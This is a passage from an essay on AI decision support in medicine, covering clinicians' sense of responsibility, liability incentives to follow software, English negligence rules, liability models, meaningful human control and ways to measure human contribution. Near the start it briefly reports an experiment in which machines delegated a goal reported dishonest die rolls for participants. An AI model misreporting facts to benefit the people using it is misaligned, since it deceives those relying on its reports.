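Palazzani's claim may also mean that professionals feel less responsible when a machine advises them. Some experiments on automation are consistent with this. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Bruno Berberian and colleagues reported that people supervising a simulated aircraft felt less in control as automation took over more of the task. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. Participants cheated much more when they could give a machine a general goal and let it report for them than when they reported the rolls themselves.

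In both experiments, people had handed over part or all of a task, whereas a doctor who receives advice still makes the decision. Feeling in control is also not the same as feeling responsible. The second experiment gave people a motive to distance themselves from what the machine did, because they profited from its lies, and doctors do not usually profit from bad advice.

Doctors' statements suggest that many still feel responsible, or at least expect others to hold them responsible. In the Sydney survey, 86% of respondents held the clinician at least partly responsible for an adverse event involving AI. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* reports interviews with clinicians who did not know who would be liable if they followed a bad recommendation. One psychiatrist said this made every AI-assisted decision feel "like standing on sand".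 Nearly all participants agreed that the lack of clear law made clinicians less willing to rely on AI.

The Jordanian interviews suggest that fear of liability can make clinicians more cautious about a system, at least while it is new. They don't show what happens after months of good advice, when following it has become routine. None of these studies measured whether professionals in that position feel less responsible, so this part of Palazzani's claim has much weaker support than the claim about attention.

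### How liability can reward agreement

Sánchez points out that a doctor who receives advice from a machine may be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information if they reject a correct one.

| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | The patient benefits and has no reason to sue. | The patient comes to harm, and the records show that the doctor disregarded a correct warning. |
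| Advice is wrong | The patient comes to harm, but the doctor can point out that an approved system gave the same answer. | The patient benefits, and the doctor usually gets no credit. |

In *Liability in AI-Driven Healthcare* (May 2026), the national bioethics committees of Portugal, Spain and Italy considered a system that is certified as highly accurate but gives only a diagnosis. They concluded that a doctor would have an incentive to always agree with it, because a doctor who rejected its diagnosis and was wrong could not pass the cost of compensation to the manufacturer.

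The strength of the incentive depends on what each mistake costs the doctor. Let p be the chance that the advice is right in a particular case, F the cost to the doctor of following wrong advice, and R the cost of rejecting right advice. Following the advice is safer for the doctor if

(1 − p) × F < p × R

or, rearranged,

p > F / (F + R)

If following wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally bad for the doctor, the doctor is safer following advice that is more than 50% likely to be right. If rejecting right advice is three times as bad for the doctor, the threshold falls to 25%. A doctor who thought the advice had only a 30% chance of being right would then still be safer following it. But if the two mistakes are equally bad for the patient, rejecting the advice would be better for the patient.

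Experiments with mock juries suggest that R is larger than F. Michael Bernstein and colleagues, whose work Bettelheim reports, gave participants simulated malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of participants sided with the plaintiff. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When AI had flagged the cancer, 78.7% sided with the plaintiff. In both cases, participants sided with the plaintiff less often when AI had agreed with the radiologist.

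Part of this difference may be justified, since a warning gives the radiologist an extra chance to find the problem. But a jury sees only the case in which the warning was right, not the false alarms the radiologist correctly dismissed on other days. Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they were told the system's error rate, so without that information some had probably assumed the software was more reliable than it was.

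The pressure is likely to be strongest when the software raises an alarm. A radiologist who accepts a false alarm may order an unnecessary scan, for which patients seldom sue, whereas one who dismisses a true alarm may miss a cancer. Bernstein worries that radiologists will protect themselves by ordering more follow-up scans and examinations, which add to costs and patients' anxiety. This could happen even if they remained attentive and skilled. Someone who looked only at how often they followed the software's advice might mistake their fear of a lawsuit for automation bias.

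The pressure may also grow as the software becomes more common. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent for failing to use a highly accurate or standard tool that would have prevented an error. The three committees distinguish two possible standards of care. Under "AI integration", careful practice includes using AI, at least in some services. Under "AI acceptance", its use is optional. Integration would tend to raise R, because a doctor who worked without the software would have to explain why.

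### The first negligence claims in England

Courts have had little opportunity to settle these questions. The barrister and ethicist Daniel Sokol reported some early cases in *Six Rules for Doctors Using AI*, a September 2026 opinion article in the medical journal BMJ. As Sánchez recounts, Sokol wrote that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, had also received referrals about doctors accused of misusing AI. These allegations don't show that AI caused harm or that any doctor was negligent.

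English courts will judge such claims mainly by existing rules. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that the Bolam test still applies. Under it, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what they did. A later case, Bolitho, added that this opinion must withstand logical scrutiny. The test is hard to apply to new software because doctors may not yet agree on how to use it.

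NHS Resolution tells clinicians to always check the results of an AI process before making a clinical decision. Its guidance lists questions that could arise in a claim, including whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately, used it in line with their training and its regulatory approval, or disregarded known limitations. A faulty tool will not normally excuse the doctor. Pye (2026) reports in *Doctors cannot blame faulty AI tool for negligence, legal experts warn* that organisations that defend doctors advise them to treat AI as "just another tool".

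This guidance makes the clinician the last safeguard against every error, a role that the experiments on attention suggest people perform badly. But the organisation bears most of the financial cost. NHS Resolution thinks patients are far more likely to claim against the NHS organisation that treated them than against a developer. Its schemes pay for negligence by NHS staff, even if they used AI outside approved processes. NHS trusts also have a "non-delegable" duty of care, which they cannot escape by giving the work to somebody else. English doctors are therefore less exposed than the mock-jury results might suggest, but they can still face a regulator's investigation, damage to their reputation or, for gross negligence, criminal charges that the schemes do not cover.

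### Three models of liability

The three committees wanted to avoid both a "liability gap" and a "liability overflow", which are much the same failures as the responsibility gap and the crumple zone. They described three ways the law could treat doctors who use AI.

| Model | The doctor's liability | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | None for relying on a trustworthy system | Doctors make full use of the system but may rely on it too much. |
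| Deviance | Full liability for every decision, including the decision to rely on AI | Doctors have reason to check the advice but may avoid useful systems. |
| Neutral | None, because a fund compensates patients without proof of fault | Doctors have little legal reason to prefer either following or rejecting the advice. |

Under the reliance model, F in the earlier formula is zero. If doctors remain liable for rejecting correct advice, their safest policy is to follow all advice, as critics of technological delegation fear. Under the deviance model, F and R are both large. If they are about equal, the doctor has no legal reason to favour agreement. But doctors must then answer for every use of the software, so they may prefer not to use it where the standard of care allows.

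Under the neutral model, developers, or the companies that fund them, would pay into an insurance fund that compensates patients without requiring them to prove who was at fault. Such proof could take years if the error might lie in the software, its training data or the way a doctor used it. The committees took the model from the World Health Organization and thought it particularly suitable for harm caused by complex systems that even their developers do not fully control. But a fund that paid for every error equally would weaken the legal incentive to prevent errors, unless developers with worse records paid more into it.

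The committees expected real legal systems to combine these models. A country could protect doctors who rely on approved software but still require them to intervene when its advice is obviously wrong. Or it could generally hold doctors liable but make manufacturers and hospitals share the cost of design failures. The committees also described a "human-in-the-reasoning" approach, in which doctors can examine a system's reasoning. They thought the law could then fairly expect doctors to spot the system's errors as they would a colleague's.

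For civil claims, they recommended that the institution should be liable by default. A patient would claim against the hospital, which could recover the money from the doctor only for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, and could also seek to recover it from the manufacturer. This has a clear advantage over making doctors pay, since the hospital chooses the software, trains the staff and decides how long each examination can take. But doctors might still be under pressure to agree with the software. If courts punished hospitals more severely for rejecting correct advice than for following wrong advice, managers could tell doctors to follow the software for the same reason that doctors might now choose to.

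The committees also wanted product liability to cover poor performance as well as danger. Software that misses a tumour has not injured anyone the way an exploding battery does, but it may have been less accurate than its users were entitled to expect. One missed tumour would rarely prove this. A system that detects 95% of tumours will still miss one in 20, so a patient would need data from many cases to show that it was defective.

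The committees proposed a "liability sandbox" instead of choosing a single model. Regulators, developers and clinicians would test different liability rules in a controlled setting before a country adopted them widely. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in October 2025, leaving European lawmakers without a common answer.

Researchers would have difficulty measuring the effects on compensation in a sandbox, because serious errors are rare and claims can take years. But if some hospitals worked under a reliance model and others under a deviance model, researchers could see within months how often doctors in each group used the software, how often they overruled it and how often they were right to do so. Patients who took part would need a guarantee that the experimental rules would not leave them without compensation.

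## What makes human control meaningful

Making a doctor liable for a decision doesn't give the doctor control over it. People disagree about what meaningful control requires. Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the phrase "meaningful human control", and philosophers and engineers have since tried to define it for other machines.

### From weapons to hospitals

In 2013 a British minister promised parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". Yet a Ministry of Defence document from 2011 had described it as "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, and had argued that this could be legal. In Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), the British campaign group objected that human control could mean very little, because a human always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission. It called for "meaningful human control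 over individual attacks", with at least three requirements:

- The operator and planners have enough information about the target area, why the system suggested a target, and the likely effects of the attack.
- A human takes a positive action to start the attack.
- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome.

Article 36 (2015) later added that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them. The group also insisted on human control over each individual attack, because control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need separate thought. A similar problem arises when a doctor accepts 50 diagnoses with one click.

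Liu and Xu (2025) report in *Human-controllable AI* that the phrase "meaningful human control" was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons by 2014. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) discusses its use in automated driving and healthcare. Today's surgical robots raise few difficulties because they mostly copy the surgeon's movements. Decision-support software is a harder case because it can change what the doctor believes before the doctor decides.

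### Tracking and tracing

The most influential definition comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility for ordinary actions. On this theory, people control an action if the process that leads to it can respond to strong reasons for acting differently and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia fails the first condition if they see a good reason to go outside and help a neighbour but can't act on it because of the phobia. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons but fails the second condition, because the reasons are somebody else's.

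Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory to people who act through machines. The process that leads to a diagnosis then includes the software, the people who design and use it, and the hospital's rules. They proposed two conditions, both of which are necessary for meaningful human control:

- Tracking: the whole system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
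- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may fairly hold them to account for its effects.

Tracking depends on what would happen in different circumstances, as well as on what does happen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well, but only because most of the wolves in its photographs stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

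Similarly, hospital software could learn to diagnose pneumonia partly from a mark that portable X-ray machines leave on the image, because staff use those machines for patients too ill to leave their beds. The software would seem accurate until the hospital started using portable machines for everybody. Even before then, its answers would not have depended properly on whether the lungs were infected, which is what doctors care about.

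Tracking requires more than getting the facts right. If a dying patient has refused further invasive tests, software that keeps recommending them may be right about the disease, but it is not responding to the patient's refusal, which is now the most important reason. The system as a whole can still track that reason if the doctor can set the recommendation aside. No system responds perfectly, so people have to decide how much reliability is enough for a particular purpose.

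Tracing can lead back to an earlier time. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, a pilot who cannot override a collision-avoidance system in time may be responsible for not having checked it before the flight. Pilots depend on engineers and inspectors for much of what they know about the system, so designers have a duty to make such checks possible.

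The same person must understand the system and recognise their own responsibility. Suppose the engineers who built a diagnostic system know that it misses small blood clots but assume that doctors will deal with this. The doctors accept responsibility for the diagnosis but believe that the software misses almost nothing. Nobody both knows about the danger and feels obliged to act on it, which creates a responsibility gap.

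### Why control does not need a button

Pressing a button does not guarantee either condition. A person who presses it by reflex whenever a light comes on has no information to weigh and no real alternative. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, nevertheless think a human must decide shortly before each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, because people can also exercise control through limits they set in advance. A city that gives automated cars their own lanes controls the danger to cyclists without anyone intervening on each journey. Wood (2025) makes a similar argument about weapons that select and engage targets without human input at the time.

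Radiologists could therefore let software clear certain low-risk scans by itself, provided they understood its error rate and accepted responsibility for the policy. They would have more control over those scans than a colleague who clicked "approve" on each one without knowing how the software worked.

But following a formal procedure is not enough for meaningful control. Before using an autonomous weapon, a commander would have to judge things such as its accuracy, whether an enemy could tamper with its software and whether anyone could switch it off in time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can do this merely because official rules require it. Similarly, a hospital committee could follow its approval procedure but rely on a sales presentation to judge the software.

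Meaningful control does not guarantee good results. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack is in control of the weapon, and is therefore to blame. A clinic manager who deliberately set software to recommend profitable but unnecessary tests would also be in control.

### Four properties that designers can build in

Tracking and tracing are too abstract for an engineer to build from. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) proposed four properties that are more practical and illustrated them with automated cars and hiring software. The table applies them to an invented emergency department, where software checks CT scans for blood clots in the lungs before a radiologist reads them.

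| Property | In the emergency department |
|---|---|
| The system has explicit moral and technical limits, and the software stays within them. | The software works only on adults, because its developers did not test it on children. Doctors may use it to choose which scan to read first, but not as their only reason for sending a patient home. |
| People and software have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits. | Doctors know that "negative" means the software found no clot, and that the patient may still have pneumonia. The designers have allowed for the fact that tired doctors ignore frequent alerts. |
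| People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility. | The radiologist can reject any result, and has the time and skill to read the scan without help. |
| Explicit links connect the software's actions to people who are aware of their responsibility. | The hospital records who chose the threshold for alerts and who accepted each result. These people knew at the time that they might have to explain their decisions. |

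The first row depends on a distinction between what a tool can do and what people ought to do with it. A hammer can be a weapon, but people ought to use it on nails. The clot-detection software might also be able to predict which patients will be expensive to treat, and the hospital would have to decide whether anyone should use it that way.

The requirement for ability and authority is the most useful one for assessing the worry about delegation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take it from earlier work on human-machine systems, and it amounts to

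responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Ability, authority and responsibility cannot be measured exactly, but their order shows what can go wrong. If the hospital blames a radiologist for a result the radiologist had no power to change, responsibility exceeds authority. If the radiologist may reject any result but has only 20 seconds to read each scan, authority exceeds ability, which includes skill, information, tools and time.

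If critics are right about deskilling, a radiologist could, over several years, lose meaningful control even if the software and the hospital's rules stayed the same. The hospital could bring its demands back in line with the radiologist's abilities by asking less, but only better training or working conditions would restore the radiologist's control.

The links between people and software must work in both directions. People who make a decision should know that they may have to answer for what the software does as a result, and investigators should be able to work back from a harm to the decisions that led to it. A computer log helps only the investigators. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that requiring links in both directions may demand more than the original tracing condition. They developed the four properties by brainstorming across several disciplines, so the list is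 a reasoned proposal rather than an experimental finding.

### What Palazzani's list leaves out

For Palazzani, meaningful control requires attention, contribution, supervision and responsibility. Some of these are closer to results of control than conditions for it.

A doctor must be attentive to control a decision as it happens. An endoscopist who is not looking at the screen cannot disagree with the software. People who control a system through limits set in advance instead focus their attention on choosing the limits and later checking the results. Supervision is a way of exercising control, but it works only if the supervisor has the power to intervene.

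Contribution is mostly a result of control, but control can exist without it. A radiologist who reads 100 scans carefully and would have rejected any wrong result is in control, even if the software makes no mistakes that day and the radiologist changes nothing. A radiologist who changes nothing for a year is more concerning, because the software has probably made some mistakes in that time. Contribution is therefore better evidence of control when measured over many cases than in a single one.

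Responsibility can be either a condition of human control or a result of it. Tracing requires someone to be aware of their responsibility, so that awareness is a condition. Deserving blame when something goes wrong is a result.

The list leaves out authority, time, information and skill. Palazzani warns that doctors may lose their skills but does not make skill a requirement of control. These omissions matter because a doctor can pay close attention and still be unable to change a bad decision. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026), a proposal for medicine, supplies some of what is missing. It would prioritise clinical judgement, prohibit forced automation, give clinicians authority over diagnostic tools, and require explainable systems and openness with patients. These requirements protect the doctor's authority, but none specifically requires that doctors have enough time.

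### Three doctors

Three hypothetical doctors illustrate how the definitions differ. The first examines every case carefully, but the hospital forbids doctors to overrule the software. The second has full authority to overrule the software but approves every result without reading it. The third is often inattentive during shifts but spent months beforehand helping to design the software to act on the doctor's own reasons.

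| Doctor | On Palazzani's list | Does the outcome track the doctor's reasons? | Does it trace to the doctor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive but forbidden to overrule | Has attention but cannot contribute | No | No, because the doctor could not change it |
| Authorised but approves everything unread | Has only formal responsibility | No | Yes, if the doctor had time to read the results |
| Inattentive, with a well-designed system | Contributed in advance but pays little attention now | Yes, in situations the doctor foresaw | Yes, if the doctor still understands the system and accepts responsibility |

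Some doctors in the United States are in a similar position to the attentive doctor. Software called NarxCare scores their patients' risk of misusing opioid painkillers, and the doctors formally decide whether to prescribe. But Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) explain in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* that a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score can face legal liability and even risk losing their licence. Many doctors may therefore feel unable to overrule the software, although no rule forbids it.

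The 2018 definition does not rule out meaningful human control in such a case, because the system might track the reasons of legislators or hospital managers. This is sometimes acceptable. For example, a hospital could reasonably stop individual doctors from overriding a check for mismatched blood before a transfusion. But Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that in medicine it is not enough to trace responsibility to just any human, because someone like a lawmaker cannot account for responsibilities that arise with a particular patient. Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, argues more generally that knowing who caused an outcome, and who knew what, does not settle who should answer for it, so tracing also needs a moral standard for choosing that person.

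Critics of technological delegation need this stricter view, because they want the professional who deals with the patient to have control.

The doctor who approves every result without reading it has only nominal control, because the decision will be the same whatever the scans show. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a manager in the same position, who has the final say over hiring but merely signs off the software's recommendations. The doctor may still deserve blame, like the drunk driver, for the earlier choice to stop reading the scans. If the doctor's managers expected 200 approvals an hour, tracing would lead to those managers.

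The inattentive doctor is the hardest case for Palazzani. Suppose the software adjusts drug doses when a patient's kidneys begin to fail, using limits the doctor worked out with its developers. On an ordinary night, patients receive the doses the doctor would have chosen after careful thought. The inattentive doctor's reasons shape the outcome far more than those of the attentive doctor who is not allowed to overrule the software.

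This control lasts only in circumstances the doctor prepared for. A new drug or an unusual patient could make the limits dangerous, and an inattentive doctor might not notice. Someone must therefore watch for such changes, although regular reviews and an alarm for unfamiliar cases might be enough. The doctor's replacement would also have less control unless they learned how the limits worked and could change them. Continuous attention is one way to keep control, and the most important one when nobody can specify the limits well in advance.

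### When reasons conflict

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify whose reasons a system should track. A patient may want to go home, a doctor may want another test and a manager may want to free the bed. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, proposes that a system should track normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, rather than motivating reasons, which are the reasons people act on. This would exclude a doctor's wish to approve everything quickly and leave early. But a system that tracked only normative reasons might ignore a patient's poorly reasoned refusal of treatment.

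Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises the deeper difficulty that even when everyone agrees on which reasons count, those reasons may not pick out one best option. The philosopher Joseph Raz's example is the choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither need be better, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and often it would not.

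Kozlovski mentions the choice of which patient should receive an organ first. Suppose a transplant would give patient A ten more years of life and patient B eight. A has waited one year and B has waited four. Software could give each patient a score by putting a weight of w on the years gained and 1 − w on the years waited:

A: 10w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 9w

B: 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w

Patient A scores higher if w is more than 0.6, and patient B does if w is less. No medical fact shows that the weight should be 0.65 rather than 0.55. The score depends on a choice somebody made when designing the software, even though it looks like a discovery about which patient has the stronger claim.

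This creates a problem for tracking because the system has no single correct response to give. Moral limits on the software's use, the first of the four design properties, would not help if both patients were eligible. Another proposal ranks reasons by how directly they influence the system's behaviour, so that in an automated car, safety would take priority over a driver's wish to take the wheel. Kozlovski doubts that such a scale could settle hard choices without inventing a unit of measurement for values that have none.

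Tracing also becomes harder. If the software recommends patient A because of the extra years of life, the doctor can repeat that reason to patient B. But if B pointed to their longer wait, the doctor could not explain why the extra years outweighed it. That explanation would have to include the trade-off the designers chose.

Human doctors face the same choices without software, so conflicting reasons do not show that meaningful control is impossible. One could reasonably reply that tracking requires the system to stay within the options that the reasons allow, and tracing requires an identifiable person or group to take responsibility for choosing among them. A transplant authority could choose the weight openly in advance, or the software could report that both patients have strong claims and leave the decision to a committee. Kozlovski notes that if such cases are common, software that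 makes no recommendation in them will not be much use. Otherwise, though, a programmer may settle a moral question for thousands of patients without realising it.

### One phrase with several aims

Another objection is that people use "meaningful human control" to mean different things. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed that the phrase was spreading without Article 36's reference to individual attacks, so it could mean control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. Kozlovski, citing Davidovic and others, describes the concept as still vague and contested in law. In medicine, writers have used it to cover a human's legal accountability, a say over how others use personal data, and doctors' authority to decide when to follow a recommendation.

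The phrase also combines different aims. Some opponents of autonomous weapons fear that machines will make more mistakes than soldiers. Others think it wrong for a machine to decide whether a person dies, however accurate it is. Others worry that nobody will be responsible. Giving a human the final say might serve the last two aims while making mistakes more common. In Goh and colleagues' trial, for example, GPT-4 alone outscored physicians who could consult it. Someone who cares only about accuracy might therefore want less human control than someone who cares about responsibility.

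A hospital needs a more exact definition of meaningful human control than diplomats do, because a vague phrase can help governments that disagree about details support the same position. The hospital should say what it wants people to control, who those people are and what the control is for. If the aim is accuracy, it can compare how well doctors and software perform together with how well each performs alone. If the aim is fair responsibility, it should check that doctors have the authority, time and information to change a decision. The tracking and tracing conditions mainly serve this second aim, and doctors could satisfy both without making patients any safer.

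### What patients know

The definitions so far focus on doctors and designers. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio add that a medical system should also track patients' knowledge and reasons. They call this requirement epistemic justice, which means not wronging people as sources of knowledge, for example by dismissing what they say because of prejudice. They regard it as a precondition for tracking, because a system cannot respond to reasons it never receives.

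NarxCare shows how this can go wrong. Its developers have not fully disclosed how it calculates scores, but critics say that travelling a long way to a doctor or pharmacy can raise them. The software may therefore mistake a patient who lives in the countryside for someone who is collecting prescriptions. In one study that Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite, a fifth of patients flagged for apparently visiting too many doctors or pharmacies had cancer. A hospital also discharged a woman with endometriosis, a painful disease of the womb lining, because she had a high score. Her record wrongly included drugs prescribed for her pet, which she might have explained if anybody had asked.

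Better data would prevent some of these mistakes, but only the patient can provide certain information, such as how pain affects daily life. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe three ways this information can be lost. Staff may treat patients as sources of data and not listen to their accounts. Patients whom doctors repeatedly disbelieve may lose confidence in their ability to explain. Others may be able to explain but keep quiet because they expect disbelief.

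Some evidence supports the first of these. Clinicians in one study said they refused to prescribe to new patients with worrying drug-monitoring records unless the patient had an acute condition they could verify. The claims about loss of confidence and silence are plausible, but they rest more on general theories of injustice than on studies of patients with NarxCare scores.

A fair hearing requires that the patient's account can change the decision when it is convincing. The doctor does not have to believe everything, so this standard still allows for the objection, which a defender of the software could raise, that some patients mislead doctors about opioids and that believing everybody would also cause harm. How much a fair hearing matters also depends on the task, because a patient can say little about whether a scan shows a tumour but a great deal about whether the side effects of treatment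 are worth bearing.

Inviting patients to help design the software would not be enough if its designers listened only to answers that fitted their own view of the problem. A hospital could also let patients see and challenge their scores. But this would achieve little if doctors who accepted a patient's explanation still feared losing their licences for acting on it.

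## How much the human contributes to the decision

A radiologist who changes none of the software's results for a year is probably contributing very little. It is harder to say how much a radiologist contributes by changing one result in ten, or whether the changes help patients. These are separate questions, because a person can greatly influence decisions and make them worse.

### Influence as a ratio of entropies

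Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure influence. They wanted to know what share of an outcome comes from the human and not from the system, which they call the human's causal responsibility. Their measure uses entropy, the amount of uncertainty about a result before anybody sees it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero, because the result is certain. If a result Z can take several values z, each with probability p(z), its entropy is

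H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The human's causal responsibility for Z, the final action, is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Here Y₁ to Yₘ are the measurements the system takes, Yₐ is its analysis of them, and Yₛ is the action it selects. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains about the final action once these are known, which Douer and Meyer attribute to the human. The ratio is 0 if the system's information completely determines the action, and 1 if that information doesn't help predict it.

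With much decision-support software, the system gives a single classification, Y, and the human then decides. The formula reduces to H(Z|Y)/H(Z).

In an invented example, software advises a caseworker to approve half of all applications and reject the other half. The caseworker departs from this advice at random in a share q of cases. Half of the final decisions are still approvals, so H(Z) is one bit, and the caseworker's score is

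−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

If q is 10%, this comes to 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.47.

| How often the caseworker departs from the advice | Score |
|---|---|
| 10% of cases | 0.47 |
| 1% of cases | 0.08 |
| Never | 0 |

A caseworker who ignored the advice and decided by tossing a coin would score 1, but one who always did the opposite of what the software advised would score 0, because the advice would still determine the decision.

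Random overruling therefore scores well, although it usually does harm. Suppose the software's advice is right in 90 of 100 cases. A caseworker who overrules ten at random will on average reverse nine right answers and correct one wrong one, leaving 82 right. A caseworker who overrules exactly the ten wrong ones gets all 100 right. If the software's errors are split evenly between approvals and rejections, both caseworkers score 0.47, because the score measures only how much they influence the decisions, not whether they improve them.

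Douer and Meyer's theory assumes a rational human who knows how good the system is and departs from its advice only because of other information. Real caseworkers also depart from the advice because they are tired or have misread the form, and the formula counts these departures as human contributions.

Capable people can also get low scores. A doctor and a system that both diagnosed every case correctly would always agree, so the doctor would score 0, even though patients would do equally well with the doctor alone. The score counts only the part of the human's decisions that could not be predicted from the system's output. A low score is therefore a reason to investigate whether control is nominal, but does not prove that it is. The score is also an average over many cases, so it cannot show who was responsible for a single missed cancer.

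Software that writes drafts needs a different measure. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) proposes using the proportion of a text's information that is also in the person's input. A doctor who supplies detailed notes for a letter would normally contribute a larger share than one who types a single line. This again measures influence, since a false detail in the notes could raise the score as easily as a true one.

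### Measured and felt contribution

Douer and Meyer compared their theory with people's behaviour in two laboratory experiments. In the first, described in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), 60 students acted as factory inspectors. They judged whether rectangles of different lengths represented intact items or defective ones, which tended to be longer. A red or green light showed a system's classification of each item.

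Each student worked with two systems, one that classified 87% of items correctly and one that classified 69% correctly. Half the students had a task easy enough that they could in principle match the more accurate system unaided. The other half had a harder task, on which they could match only the less accurate system. Students then rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student's own ability | System | Contribution of an ideal user | Measured contribution | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
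|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Lower | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Higher | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Higher | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

As the theory predicted, students contributed less when the system was better. The main exception was that weaker students with the accurate system contributed almost four times as much as an ideal user would have. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. Douer and Meyer concluded that these students overestimated their own ability compared with the system's.

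The students judged their contributions quite well. Across the groups in both experiments, the average contribution students felt they had made correlated at 0.94 with the average measured contribution. But students' ratings of their contributions depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had actually contributed.

This gives some support to the claim that good advice makes people feel less responsible, for which there was otherwise only weak evidence. However, misclassifying a rectangle harmed nobody, and most of the questions were about how far students had relied on the system, not whether they would answer for a mistake. One question was about whether another person using the system would remain responsible for the classification. Average agreement was 5.9 when the system was less accurate, and 5.0 or 4.3 when it was accurate, depending on the students'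 own ability. The students thus saw less human responsibility when the system was good, but they still saw some.

In the second experiment, 30 students of lower ability used two systems that were equally good at distinguishing defective items from intact ones. The designers had set one system to flag items at the slightest sign of a defect. It caught 99.6% of defects but also flagged 65% of intact items. The students' measured contribution was 85% with this system and 43% with the other. But their results were much worse with the more sensitive system, where they distinguished defective items no better than they could in principle have done alone.

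A hospital could therefore raise its doctors' scores by buying software that gives too many false alarms. Palazzani requires humans to contribute to decisions, but a minimum score would be a bad way to enforce this, because it would reward hospitals for buying poor software and doctors for overruling good advice.

### Correcting errors and spoiling right answers

To find out whether people improve a system's results, researchers need to know how well the system performs without them. The combined accuracy is

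system's accuracy + errors corrected − right answers spoiled

with each term expressed as a share of all cases. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe experiments in which the balance went in opposite directions, although the AI was equally accurate in both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
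| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People made the AI's answers worse on hotel reviews, where they spoiled four more answers than they corrected per 100 reviews, but improved them on birds, where they corrected 17 more than they spoiled per 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

"When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful" combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

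In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. The result therefore mainly concerns the arrangement that defenders of human control usually recommend. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. In these, the combination did slightly better than either alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

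Most of the AI in these experiments was not generative. The same researchers have since examined generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), in which AI agents find new experiments and extract the results. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. The agents may also have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the results are close to those from 2024, even though almost none of the experiments are the same.

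The best-known medical example, now mainly of historical interest, is a trial that Goh and colleagues ran in late 2023, in which GPT-4 alone scored much higher than the physicians who could consult it. The researchers had refined their instructions to the model, whereas the physicians wrote theirs as they went along. Goh and colleagues warned against using the result to justify diagnosis without doctors, because human clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts of each case.

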